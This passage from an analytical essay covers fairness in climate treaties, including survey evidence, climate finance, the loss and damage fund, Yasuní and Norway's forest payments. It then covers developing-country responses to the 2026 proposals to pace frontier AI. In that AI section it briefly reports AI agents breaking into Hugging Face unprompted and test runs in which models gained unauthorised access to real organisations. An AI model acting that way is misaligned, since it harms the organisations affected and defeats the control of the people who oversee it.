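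Self-interest doesn't fully explain these preferences. The Americans' least favourite rule was the equal right to emit, though a rule based on historical emissions would have cost their country more. The survey also stated each household's bill separately from the rule, so people were probably judging what was fair to their country as well as protecting their own money. The Chinese sample was urban and unusually well educated, with 43% holding a university degree, so it is weak evidence of opinion in the countryside.

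### How the design of a treaty affects support

Bechtel and Scheve (2012), in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, asked 8,500 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to choose between imaginary climate agreements. The researchers varied six features randomly and independently, including the cost per household, the number of countries taking part and the rule for sharing the cost, so that they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

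Cost had the largest effect on support. Raising it from 0.5 to 1% of national income reduced support by 10 percentage points, and raising it to 2% reduced support by about 25. Compared with an agreement among 20 countries, one with 80 had 9 points more support and one with 160 had 15 points more. Respondents also played a small game with gift cards, and those who gave more when their partner gave more were nearly twice as sensitive to how many countries took part.

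The least popular way to share the cost was for only rich countries to pay. Sharing it by current emissions won 5 to 7 points more support. Sharing it by past emissions was about as popular, as was having rich countries pay more than poor ones. Voters in these four countries seemed willing to pay the larger share, as long as poorer countries paid something. This makes Kyoto's exemption for poorer countries look like a political mistake, though a fairly small one, because a higher cost reduced support by more.

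*A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan, 2013), a summary from Stanford University, reports that changing the features of an agreement could turn majority opposition into majority support in three of the four countries. In the United States, it raised support only from 29% to 47%, short of a majority.

Later work supports the point about reciprocity. In 2019, Michael Bechtel, Kenneth Scheve and Elisabeth van Lieshout asked 2,000 people in each of France, Germany and Britain about a carbon tax. According to ECONtribute, a German research cluster, they found that people were more willing to bear the cost if other countries contributed too.

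### Support in twenty countries

The largest survey gives a more hopeful result. In *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025) analysed a 2021 survey of 40,680 people in 20 countries. One question was how to divide a fixed world total of emissions among countries as tradeable shares. In every country, at least 84% of those with an opinion wanted the shares to be in proportion to population. Dividing them in proportion to current emissions was the least popular option everywhere.

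This seems to contradict Carlsson and colleagues, whose American respondents liked equal rights least, but the questions were different. Carlsson and colleagues showed people what each rule would cost and made them choose, whereas respondents to the 2021 survey could approve of several rules and were not told who would lose. They were told the costs of a global carbon tax that would fund a basic income for everyone on Earth, and support for it in rich countries was 28 points lower than for the tradeable shares.

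Fabre and colleagues therefore ran new surveys in 2023 with 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain. They described a plan that would sell emission permits to companies and divide the money equally among the world's adults, and explained that a typical person in the respondent's country would lose financially. Even so, 54% of Americans and 76% of Europeans supported it. To check whether people meant it, the researchers asked some of them to sign a petition whose results would go to their head of state's office. Support fell 7 points to 69% in Europe and did not change significantly in the United States. The researchers also ran a separate test that hid individual answers, and found no sign that people were exaggerating their support to look good.

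These respondents had not heard months of campaigning against the plan, as voters would before a real decision. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's press release *Encouraging findings on public acceptance of global climate policy* (2025), Fabre wonders why governments are not making faster progress if the public is so willing, and says the role of interest groups is still unclear. The surveys also found that people preferred global plans to increases in their own country's foreign aid, partly because they wanted other rich countries to pay too.

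On this evidence, most people in rich countries care about the cost and about whether others are contributing, but don't insist that poor countries contribute equally. A formula that requires a little from India and a lot from the United States may be easier to defend to American voters than a complete exemption for India. China's share would still be hard to agree on, because the formulas differ most about China and Chinese citizens feel strongly about which one is fair.

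### Whether anyone has measured suspicion

Lange and colleagues came closest to measuring the claim about motives. They asked respondents why each party supported the rule that mattered most to it, and offered "material self-interest" as one possible reason. The table shows how many thought self-interest played an important role.

| Party being judged | Respondents from the EU | Respondents from the G77 and China |
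|---|---|---|
| European Union | 52% | 71% |
| G77 and China | 97% | 75% |
| Russia | 94% | 82% |
| United States | 97% | 91% |

Both groups judged their own side more kindly than the other side did. But the Europeans were more cynical about developing countries than people from developing countries were about Europe. Most respondents from the G77 and China also credited the EU with better motives. Of those who answered, 89% thought public concern about fairness was important to the EU's position, and 83% thought it wanted to make the negotiations easier.

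A government can be selfish without wanting to hold anyone back. None of these studies asked whether people thought rich countries supported climate limits to keep their lead, or whether a fairer formula would change that belief. A survey could test this by showing different groups of officials in India or Nigeria the same proposal with different cost shares, then asking what they thought its sponsors wanted.

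Kartha and colleagues did not expect a formula to remove the distrust. They thought developing countries feared that if they accepted a fair share, rich countries would hold them to it while avoiding their own. This fear had grown out of rich countries' repeated failures to deliver promised money and technology, and Kartha and colleagues believed that trust would have to improve before governments could agree on any formula.

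## Money as compensation, promised and delivered

Broken promises about money did much to create the distrust that Kartha and colleagues described. Developing countries have sought help with the cost of acting, such as building a solar plant instead of a coal plant, and redress for damage that warming has already done. Some have also asked for payment for leaving a resource unused, such as oil under a forest. A loan can work for a solar plant, which earns the money to repay it, but it does little for a family that lost its house in a flood and would then owe the price of a new one.

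### The $100 billion promise

Climate finance, meaning money for cutting emissions or adapting to warming, got its best-known target at Copenhagen in December 2009. With the talks close to collapse, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said the United States would help raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020 if other large emitters let outsiders check what they were doing. Leaders included the figure in the accord they settled the next day. Some experts had put the need as high as $400 billion a year, according to NRDC's *To Speed Up Climate Progress, Support for Developing Countries Is Key*, and the group's climate finance director calls the $100 billion figure "more or less a compromise".

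Rich countries promised to "mobilise" the money jointly, so no country owed a particular amount. The money could come from public and private sources, and a private bank's investment in a wind farm could count if public money had attracted it. The accord also left open whether loans counted in full.

The OECD, which tracks the goal at the donors' request, found that the donors missed it in 2020 and 2021. They first passed it in 2022, with $115.9 billion, two years late according to the OECD's *Developed countries materially surpassed their USD 100 billion climate finance commitment* (2024). The total reached $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024. Governments had extended the goal to 2025, but the OECD expects no figures for that year before 2027.

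When the OECD reported $62 billion in climate finance for 2014, India's finance ministry rejected its method and replied that the only hard figure available was about $2.2 billion from dedicated climate funds.

### How a loan counts

Loans made up 67% of public climate finance in 2024 and grants 29%, according to OECD figures that Argus Media reported. The OECD counts both at face value. Suppose a rich country's development bank lends $100 million for 20 years, collects interest every year and gets the $100 million back at the end. If the bank could have earned 5% on a similar loan elsewhere, it gives up $100 million minus today's value of the interest and principal it receives, discounted at 5%. The last column shows the same calculation for a borrower that would otherwise pay 12%.

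| Form of the $100 million | Amount counted | What the lender gives up | What the borrower gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Loan at 3% | $100 million | $25 million | $67 million |
| Loan at 5% | $100 million | Nothing | $52 million |

Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, a note for the charity Oxfam, estimate that rich countries actually gave up $32.5 to $44.5 billion in 2024, at most a third of the OECD's total. They attribute most of the gap to loans and a smaller part to projects that are only partly about climate. When a donor had marked climate as a secondary goal, their lower estimate generally included 30% of the money.

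Another part of the gap comes from the kinds of finance the goal allowed donors to count. The OECD's total for 2024 includes $30.5 billion of private investment and $4.6 billion of export credits, which are government loans and guarantees that help a country's own firms sell abroad. Oxfam's upper estimate is about 44% of the $101.6 billion of public finance alone.

Kowalzig and colleagues don't dispute the OECD's arithmetic. The OECD's figure fairly measures whether rich countries raised the money they promised. Even a loan that costs the lender nothing can make a solar plant affordable where private banks charge 12%. But for anyone who regards the money as compensation for harm, a figure much closer to Oxfam's is more appropriate.

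Little of the money goes to the poorest countries. Low-income countries received $9.6 billion in 2024, or 7% of the total, and only a quarter of the total was for adaptation, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). Lenders prefer power stations to adaptation projects such as sea walls, which earn no income.

It is also unclear how much of the money is new. The 1992 convention promised "new and additional" resources without saying what they should be additional to. Rich countries had also promised to spend 0.7% of their national income on aid, which few of them do. The aid charity CARE estimated in 2023 that only 7% of the public climate finance reported for 2011–20 was on top of that 0.7%. A donor that moves aid money from schools to solar panels can report more climate finance without giving more in total.

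### The $300 billion goal and India's objection

In November 2024 governments met in Baku, Azerbaijan, to set the next climate finance goal. Developing countries asked for $1.3 trillion a year. The governments called on "all actors" to work towards that amount by 2035, from all public and private sources. The firmer goal was $300 billion a year, with developed countries "taking the lead".

Chandni Raina, an official from India's finance ministry, had asked to speak before the decision, but the conference president brought down his gavel first. When she got the floor, she called the document "nothing more than an optical illusion" and said India opposed it. She said the sum was far too small and would arrive too late. She also objected that the document let rich countries escape their responsibility by relying on private investors and on developing countries themselves, but the decision stood.

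The new goal is a smaller increase than it looks. At 2.5% inflation, $300 billion in 2035 will buy what $229 billion bought in 2024, about two-thirds more than rich countries raised that year. The new goal also includes all of the development banks' lending, whereas the old one included only the part that the OECD attributed to rich countries. Those banks provided $103 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2025, about 70% of it attributable to rich countries, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026). This change therefore adds about $31 billion a year without anyone paying more.

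By late 2026 the banks were still lending more, but governments were promising much less. Total foreign aid fell by 23% in 2025, the largest drop on record, and the United States accounted for most of the decline. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) puts new public pledges for the rest of the decade more than 70% below earlier ones. Britain was the only major donor to have made a new pledge. Germany, France and Japan had not yet done so, and nobody expected one from the United States. The Green Climate Fund, the main UN climate fund, reports record approvals in *GCF financing tops USD 3 billion for consecutive record year* (2026), but a fund can approve projects using money that donors promised years earlier.

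Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* warned that public climate finance might fall to $73–79 billion in 2025. That now looks too pessimistic, because rich countries' share of the development banks' lending alone came to about $72 billion. But more of the total will be loans. Carbon Brief reports that at Antalya, many developing countries complained about the lack of progress on finance, and governments did not reach a decision on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation.

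### Damage without liability

Small island states have wanted compensation since the convention was being negotiated. In 1991 Vanuatu proposed on their behalf that industrialised countries fund an insurance pool to compensate the islands for rising seas, but the convention left it out.

The Paris Agreement included an article on "loss and damage", the UN's term for harm that countries can't prevent or adapt to. In exchange, the United States insisted on a sentence in the accompanying decision stating that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". That sentence limits what countries can claim under the article but leaves their rights under other rules intact, as several island states declared when they joined. In 2025 the International Court of Justice found that the ordinary law on reparation still applies.

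Developing countries won a fund for loss and damage in 2022, and governments set it up in Dubai a year later, again without accepting liability. Between those two decisions, John Kerry, by then the American climate envoy, told Congress that the United States would "under no circumstances" pay reparations. The United States pledged $17.5 million to the fund in Dubai and left its board in March 2025.

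Contributions to the loss and damage fund are voluntary. Donors pledged $661 million in Dubai but only about $144 million over the next two years, according to Climate Funds Update (2026). Palmuu (2026) reports in *Loss & Damage Fund* that by July 2026 the fund had $474 million available and requests for $2.8 billion. Donors had not signed agreements for $197 million of their pledges and had not paid another $128 million that they had signed for. At that month's meeting, the board considered four requests, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, and approved none. ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* calculates that the fund could support about 20 of the 176 requests it had received.

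In August 2026, floods after an avalanche of ice and rock killed more than 1,400 people in Nepal and left over 5,000 missing. The board of the UN climate disaster fund held an emergency meeting in October and set aside $20 million for Nepal, the most a country can request at once. This was the fund's first allocation to any country, and it equals 0.4% of the $4.78 billion Nepal's government needs for rebuilding. Nepal still had to submit a full proposal, and the fund had not yet paid any money to anyone, according to The New Indian Express' *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million aid for Nepal* (2026). The EU's representative said the decision should not be a precedent.

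In Antalya, developing countries wanted the fund to develop a standing procedure for fast payments. Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* that the EU called this "micro-managing" the board, and that the final text mentions the idea only indirectly and dropped a sentence about the importance of adequate and predictable resources.

A voluntary fund can still help people, and $20 million will repair some bridges. But it can't do much to answer the fairness claim, because donors give on the understanding that they owe nothing.

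### What over-emitters might owe

In *Compensation for atmospheric appropriation* (2023), Andrew Fanning and Jason Hickel estimated the debt that rich countries refuse to recognise. They assigned each of 168 countries a share, in proportion to its population, of the carbon dioxide that the world could emit while staying within 1.5°C of warming. They added up each country's emissions from 1960 onward, assuming that every country would cut them to zero by 2050.

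Compensation = (emissions from 1960 to 2050 − fair share) × carbon price

If a country's fair share is 10 billion tonnes and it emits 30 billion, it has used 20 billion tonnes belonging to others. At $100 a tonne, it would owe $2 trillion. Fanning and Hickel took their prices from scenarios in which the world limits warming to 1.5°C, so the prices are high and rise over time.

By this method, countries that exceed their shares would owe $192 trillion by 2050, or more than $6 trillion a year. Rich countries would owe $170 trillion of it, and the United States alone $80 trillion. India would receive $57 trillion and China $15 trillion.

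Like other fair-share formulas, this one depends on the start year, and Fanning and Hickel tested 1850 and 1992 as alternatives. China would receive money, although it emits more than any other country, because it has a large population and because they assume it will reach zero by 2050, ten years earlier than it has promised.

A carbon price in such a scenario reflects the cost of avoiding a tonne of emissions, which may be very different from the cost of the damage that tonne does. Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino estimated in 2018 that climate damage which developing countries could not avoid by adapting would cost them $290 to $580 billion a year by 2030. Even that annual cost is several hundred times the total that donors have pledged to the loss and damage fund. Fanning and Hickel's figure is better understood as the price of unequal use of the atmosphere than as the cost of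 repairing climate damage, and no court is likely to order anyone to pay it.

### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered not to drill for oil in part of Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon. The park has some of the richest wildlife on Earth and is home to indigenous groups who avoid contact with outsiders. About 846 million barrels lay under it, a fifth of the country's known reserves. Correa asked the rest of the world for $3.6 billion over 13 years, half of what his government expected to earn from drilling. Ecuador would forgo the other half as its own contribution.

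The government calculated that leaving the oil in the ground would prevent 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. That works out at about $9 a tonne, which was cheap, but other producers would probably have sold more oil to fill part of the gap, so the real cut in emissions would have been smaller.

Correa's promise never to drill was hard to make believable because he could not bind later presidents. His government therefore offered larger donors certificates entitling them to a refund if Ecuador ever extracted the oil. But a government desperate enough to drill might also refuse to pay, and in December 2008 Correa had stopped payments on some of Ecuador's foreign bonds, which he called illegitimate. He also kept a plan to drill in case the money did not come.

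Correa rejected a draft agreement at the beginning of 2010 because he thought it gave donors too much say over how Ecuador spent the money, and his foreign minister resigned. That August the government and the UN's development programme set up a trust fund with seats for both Ecuador and the donors. Germany had been the most promising supporter, but its new development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to contribute because he did not want to set a precedent of paying countries for not doing something.

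On 15 August 2013 Correa gave up, saying the world had failed Ecuador. The fund had received $13.3 million, less than 0.4% of what he had asked for. Ecuador's parliament approved drilling in October, and the state oil company began pumping in 2016.

Campaigners had meanwhile gathered more than 750,000 signatures for a referendum, but the electoral council rejected over half of them. The constitutional court did not allow the vote until 2023. On 20 August that year, 59% of voters chose to leave the remaining oil in the ground, although the state oil company warned that this would cost the country $13.8 billion over two decades. The court gave the government a year to stop extraction, but the government closed the first of more than 200 wells in August 2024 and said the rest would take until 2029.

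Ecuadorians thus accepted the sacrifice without the payment, though by then drilling had damaged part of the area. The result weakens the assumption that a poor country will always choose extraction. It does not excuse the donors, whose refusal left Ecuador to bear the cost even though it has caused very little warming.

### Norway's payments for forests

Norway has had more success by paying after the event. In 2008 it promised up to $1 billion to Brazil's new Amazon Fund, which Brazil's national development bank runs. The amount Brazil could raise depended on how far deforestation fell below its average over an earlier ten-year period:

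Maximum payment = hectares saved × carbon dioxide per hectare × $5

In 2010, for example, Brazil cleared about 7,000 square kilometres of the Amazon, compared with an average of 19,500 between 1996 and 2005. The difference was 1.25 million hectares, each of which would have released about 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide if cleared, so Brazil could have asked donors for up to $2.3 billion. Donors paid far less than that. Norway gave about $1.2 billion over the fund's first decade.

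Norway did not choose the Amazon Fund's projects, and because it paid only after deforestation had fallen, it did not risk Brazil taking the money and cutting down the trees anyway. But much of the fall in deforestation came from satellite monitoring and police work that began before the fund existed, so the payments did more to reward the decline than to cause it. In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro's government dissolved the committees that oversaw the fund, and Norway suspended its payments as deforestation rose, with neither country owing the other anything. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva restarted the fund when he returned to office in January 2023, and deforestation fell again.

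Indonesia had a worse experience. In 2010 Norway offered the country up to $1 billion on similar terms, and Indonesia stopped issuing new licences to clear certain forests. Norway later agreed that Indonesia had prevented 11.2 million tonnes of emissions in 2016–17, worth $56 million at $5 a tonne. The two governments then argued over how to transfer the money, and in September 2021 Indonesia ended the agreement because it had still not been paid. They signed a new one a year later, and Norway paid the $56 million soon afterwards, more than five years after the emission reductions it was paying for.

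### Energy transition partnerships

At Glasgow in 2021, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU promised South Africa $8.5 billion to help it move away from coal. Larger groups of donors made similar agreements with Indonesia and Vietnam the next year.

| Country | Announced | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | November 2021 | $8.5 billion | Mostly governments and public lenders |
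| Indonesia | November 2022 | $20 billion | Half public, half private |
| Vietnam | December 2022 | $15.5 billion | Half public, half private |

Grants made up less than 5% of the money in each agreement. Some of the loans were still valuable. South Africa's treasury borrowed €600 million from French and German public banks in 2022 at between 3 and 4%, when it would have paid nearly 9% on the market. But loans are poorly suited to work such as retraining coal miners, which, unlike building a wind farm, brings in no income to repay them.

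South Africa closed one old coal station, Komati, in October 2022, and the World Bank provided $497 million to convert the site and help workers, but new jobs came slowly. Amid long power cuts, the state electricity company postponed closing three other stations until 2030. Indonesia's government dropped its plan to close the Cirebon-1 coal plant early. The recipients are therefore partly responsible for the failure, because they had agreed to more than they found politically possible.

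In March 2025 the United States left all three partnerships. It withdrew about $1 billion it had pledged to South Africa and more than $3 billion pledged to the other two, mostly commercial loans it had not yet made. The other donors stayed, and South Africa still had pledges of about $12.8 billion because other countries had joined. Before the formal exit, Indonesia's climate envoy, Hashim Djojohadikusumo, had called its partnership a failure and asked why his country should comply with the Paris Agreement if the United States would not. Other Indonesian officials said donors had approved around $1 billion by then.

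### What makes a promise of money believable

The Multilateral Fund, which paid developing countries to give up ozone-destroying chemicals, remains the best of these arrangements from a recipient's point of view.

| Arrangement | Who controls the money | When it arrives | What happens if donors don't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund (ozone) | Equal numbers of rich and developing countries | During the work | A country can ask members to review its duties |
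| Loss and damage fund | Board with a majority from developing countries | After the board approves a request | Nothing |
| Amazon Fund | Brazil's development bank | After deforestation falls | Brazil can stop cooperating |
| Energy partnerships | Each lender | Project by project | Nothing |

Developing countries hold 14 of the 26 seats on the loss and damage board, but that control is worth little without money, and so far they have had hardly any to distribute. Still, Correa's rejection of the 2010 draft suggests that control can still determine whether a government accepts an offer, particularly if that government believes it is owed the payment.

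The timing of payment determines who bears the risk. Norway risked nothing in Brazil because it paid for results, while Indonesia had to wait years for its money after keeping its side of the deal. Ecuador wanted donors to pay early for a promise to leave its oil in the ground forever. Paying for each year the oil stayed there would have divided the risk better. Donors could have stopped paying when drilling began, and Ecuador could have drilled if the payments stopped, though the oil would have been safe only as long as both sides kept to the deal.

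Whether the money is new affects both the loss claim and the fairness claim. A country that receives a solar plant instead of a hospital has not been compensated. The only reliable test is to compare the money with a baseline agreed in advance, such as a donor's aid spending in a given year, and governments have never agreed on one for climate finance.

Donors' failure to honour their pledges has become the most pressing problem. The United States cancelled about $4 billion of pledges to the Green Climate Fund in 2025. It had never signed agreements for the full sum, so the fund had not relied on the money. In May 2026 Britain halved the £1.6 billion it had pledged in 2023. This cut was smaller, but Britain had signed an agreement for the money, so losing it disrupted the fund's budget, according to NRDC.

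Other recipients noticed. Part of the loss and damage fund's money consists of promissory notes, a government's written promises to pay when asked. According to Palmuu, South Africa's Richard Sherman warned his fellow board members in July against "spending what we actually don't have". The French member and the World Bank, which looks after the fund's money, replied that the notes were as good as cash. They may well be right in law, but Britain's signature was also supposed to guarantee payment.

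The defaults are poor evidence that rich countries want to hold others back. The United States abandoned climate payments along with much of its other aid, and Britain cut its aid to pay for defence. But whatever the motive, a developing country deciding whether to accept a limit has good reason to want the money first, or the right to relax its own efforts if the money stops.

A few sources of money don't depend on a new decision by a donor each year. The Adaptation Fund, a small UN fund that helps countries cope with warming, will receive 5% of the credits from the carbon market created under the Paris Agreement. Governments can't quietly withhold that share, though its value depends on the number of credits issued and their price.

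## How developing countries have answered calls to slow AI

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development of frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. China's government dismissed the calls, and Chinese commentators said that the Americans wanted to stay ahead, much as List had said of Britain and free trade. Elsewhere in the developing world, those who joined the debate mostly discussed how to get access to AI, pay for it and have a say in its rules.

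### The letter and the two essays

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary and were not asking for an immediate slowdown. Willison (2026) reports that 1,324 people had signed. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei.

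Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He warned that AI was now helping to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed by an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

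He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company, and he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him.

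On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI, but still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

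These proposals apply to companies that build frontier models, so they would not directly limit a software firm in Kenya or Peru. They also came from companies, whereas governments proposed the climate limits. In September the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium because he thought the United States would lose its edge over China.

### What China's government said

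Two days after Amodei's September essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, also quotes him asking all parties to promote "open and inclusive development". In that account, he did not accuse the Americans of trying to hold China back.

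He was more conciliatory the next day, when a reporter asked how China assessed the risks. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports him saying that China gave equal weight to development and security and wanted safeguards strengthened promptly so that AI would not get out of control. He pointed to a new edition of China's AI safety framework, which officials had published the day before. He also said no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main place to negotiate.

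China's minister of state security also warned about AI in an essay published the same weekend, listing six main risks, including a threat to the country's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

China's government therefore seems to accept that much of the danger is real, but it objects to who is proposing the remedy and where governments would agree on it. Under Amodei's plan, democracies would agree on common standards among themselves and bring in China separately. Developing countries made a similar complaint at Copenhagen in 2009, when the Danish hosts shared a draft with only a few governments. At the UN, China would have a voice from the start and could expect some support from the G77.

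### What Chinese commentators said

Commentators made the accusation that Guo had avoided. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Communist Party's Global Times, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that companies struggling to keep their lead "want everyone else to slow down". Ma predicted that no company would actually slow down. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, thought that talk of runaway AI gave companies a face-saving excuse for huge investments that had not won them an overwhelming lead. The newspaper is unlikely to print views that the Party wants to suppress, though neither commentator speaks for the government.

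Amodei's statements give some support to this claim about motive. He wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In November he said the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. He also wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first. There is little evidence in the climate record that rich countries wanted limits in order to keep poorer ones behind, but Amodei, a leading advocate of limiting AI, openly wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

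Amodei's proposal is weakest on sharing technology, since he would keep from China the chips it needs to catch up. He fears what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI, and he does not say the same about India or Brazil. He also proposes to limit his own company, unlike the governments that ended loans for gas projects abroad while licensing new fields at home. Anthropic's 14-day delay counts against Ma's prediction, though it is much shorter than the wait he wants the law to require.

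### China as a frontier power

China still calls itself a developing country and usually negotiates alongside the G77, but it and the United States produce most frontier models. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%.

By other measures China is much further behind. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, cites figures from the same index showing that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. The comparison leaves out China's state spending, which is substantial. The report also cites a count of about 4,400 data centres in the United States, 369 in China and 260 in all of Africa. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports an analysis which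 found that American models received 93% of visits to the main chatbot websites in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6%.

An exemption for every country that calls itself developing would therefore leave China, one of the two leading AI powers, free of limits, which is a worse version of the problem Kyoto had with China. Other developing countries might not defend such an exemption. Several of the critics from India and Africa described below include both Chinese and American companies among those that already dominate AI.

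### BRICS and India

Leaders of the BRICS countries met in New Delhi in September, around the time of Amodei's first essay. *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (MK, 2026), a column in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, reports that in their declaration the leaders called for access to AI, safety, security and cooperation, particularly for the Global South, and promised digital skills. They recognised AI's risks but did not propose any restraint on frontier development. BRICS members on three continents took this position, including Brazil, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, India and China. They probably agreed most of the wording before the essay appeared, so the declaration can't be read as a rejection of Amodei's plan.

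At the summit, President Xi Jinping proposed that BRICS countries cooperate on open-source AI and large language models. This offered other governments something they wanted, while Amodei's plan would mainly protect them from a danger that many of them do not consider the most important.

CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reports that analysts consider wider adoption of AI, and managing its consequences, a more immediate concern for India because the country is not yet advancing the frontier of AI.

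The Pioneer's columnist, Mithun MK, disagreed with that order of priorities. He argued that nobody should base policy on a researcher's worst-case forecast, but that AI companies' repeated failures were already reason enough to act. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, which found three cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to real organisations. He wanted India to open talks with the United States and China on a limited agreement that would include outside inspectors and a fixed review date. Under the agreement, set levels of capability would trigger more testing or a temporary halt.

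He also stated the ladder-kicking charge as a condition, writing that a pause must not help American and Chinese companies "preserve their lead". Without wider access to AI, public computing power and systems in local languages, he argued, a pause would keep the existing hierarchy in place. He accepted the goal but objected to the terms, as Villèle did when he answered Canning about French tariffs.

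His point about fairness supports a slowdown. He thought countries without frontier companies deserved a say before they had to deal with the disruption. These countries are in a similar position to small island states, which did little to cause climate change and want the large emitters to cut emissions faster.

### Asking for differentiated responsibilities in AI

Two networks of civil society groups from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, had already asked for common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) in AI when the employees published their letter. They made the request in a joint statement for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CIPESA (2026), a digital policy organisation for East and Southern Africa that belongs to the alliance, published the text.

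The networks argued that trade, tax and patent rules move wealth from poor countries to rich ones, which makes it harder for poor countries to build digital infrastructure and skills. They wanted governments to remedy this by committing to "underwrite" AI infrastructure and models led by communities in developing countries. They were asking for assistance, like the money that Annex II countries owe under the climate convention, and did not use CBDR to decide who should slow down and by how much. They based the request mainly on harm that rich countries had done, which would make the money a debt. Governments would still have to accept that debt in an agreement, because CBDR does not automatically apply to AI.

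The networks also wanted AI developers to follow the precautionary principle, which calls for care before there is proof of harm. They asked for a worldwide moratorium on selling or using systems that seriously threaten human rights, such as spyware, social scoring and autonomous weapons. The moratorium would ban particular uses, while Amodei wants to slow the growth of models' general abilities, so someone could support either without the other.

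The South Centre, a policy organisation of developing-country governments, including those of Brazil, Nigeria, South Africa, India and China, spoke at the same meeting. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called AI "first and foremost a development issue" and asked for a global fund for AI, mandatory technology transfers, support for open-source models and a real part in setting safety standards. It added that access to AI means little to people who have not had help building the ability to use it. The statement came three weeks before the employees' letter and took no position on a slowdown, but its requests are a reasonable guide to what many of these governments would want in return for supporting one.

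### Whether a slowdown would freeze the order

The worry that slowing AI would keep the current leaders ahead predates the 2026 proposals. In *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, LaForge (2024) argued that calls to pause AI would entrench the power of large companies in rich countries and hamper new companies elsewhere. He wrote that rich countries feared the misuse of AI, while developing countries worried more about "missed use", or missing out on its benefits for farming, health and schools.

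Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on how governments design it. Suppose a leading company's best model scores 100 on some ability scale, a follower's scores 80, and each would normally gain 12 points a year.

| Rule | Leader after three years | Follower after three years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| Both stop | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Both go at half speed | 118 | 98 | 20 |
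| Only the leader goes at half speed | 118 | 116 | 2 |
| Neither may pass 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 |

A complete stop preserves the leader's advantage while the stop lasts. Halving both sides' speed also favours the leader, because the follower then needs 40 months instead of 20 to reach the leader's present level. If only the leader slows down, the follower nearly catches up. A shared cap on capability lets the follower catch up completely, so it is the opposite of kicking away the ladder, at least for companies that can afford to reach the cap.

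In practice, followers might gain less than the table suggests. They learn from the leaders' published research, and some train their models on the answers of better ones, which is called distillation, so a slower leader would give them less to copy. Export controls would also slow them, and Amodei wants to combine those controls with pacing so that the gap does not close. For China, that combination would come closer than a cap alone to the frozen order that MK feared.

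### What slower frontier research would cost poorer countries

Most developing countries are not trying to build frontier models. Cai and Guan sort developing countries into four groups. Most members of the African Union want AI mainly for development, while Southeast Asian countries try to balance outside rules against their own needs. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want more control over their technology and rules. Small island states in the Pacific and the Caribbean rely on regional and international bodies. Limits on training large models would mostly affect countries like India and the Gulf states, which want to build their own and have some of the means to do so.

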